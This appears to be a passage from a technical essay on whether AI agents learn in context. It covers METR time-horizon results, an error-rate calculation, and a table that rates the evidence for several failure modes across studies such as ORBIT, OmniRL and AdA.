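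Progress is less even on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

A longer horizon doesn't show that a model learns better from its history. Suppose a task needs one correct decision per minute of human work, and any mistake ruins it. A one-hour horizon then requires an error rate of about 1.1% per decision, and a 27-hour horizon about 0.04%. Better knowledge or reasoning could produce that improvement without any learning during the task. The horizon is also measured in human time, so the model's history on a 27-hour task may be fairly short.

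Testing old and new models on the same unfamiliar task, with and without a record of earlier attempts, would show how much of the progress comes from learning in context.

### The evidence for each failure

| Failure | Scale tested | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | Parameters (ORBIT, 4 to 14 billion) | More success in later episodes of new games | Weak: two games, loss under shift unknown |
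| Too few training tasks | Number of tasks (OmniRL, 100 to 128,000) | Gap between training and unseen tasks nearly disappears | Strong, but only for small random tasks |
| Too similar training tasks | Parameters (AdA, 6 to 75 million) | Scores in an empty room fall beyond 42 million | Moderate: one agent, different teachers |
| Fixed policy | Parameters and training steps (ICRL4AHT) | Modest gains in familiar kitchens, smaller ones in new kitchens | Weak: the partner often decides the score |
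| Stalled exploration | Parameters and memory (AdA) | Higher scores on sparse-reward tasks | Indirect: no separate measure of exploration |
| Outgrown context window | Memory and training episodes (AdA) | Longer memory helps if training runs are longer too | Moderate: one agent |
| Task change partway through | No controlled comparison known | Unknown | None |
| Misleading history | Parameters (language models, 111 million to 13 billion) | Less pull from counterfactual context, more from random context | Moderate for language models, indirect for reinforcement learners |
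| Self-conditioning | Parameters (language models) | Higher accuracy, but no less sensitivity to earlier errors | Strong for one controlled task |
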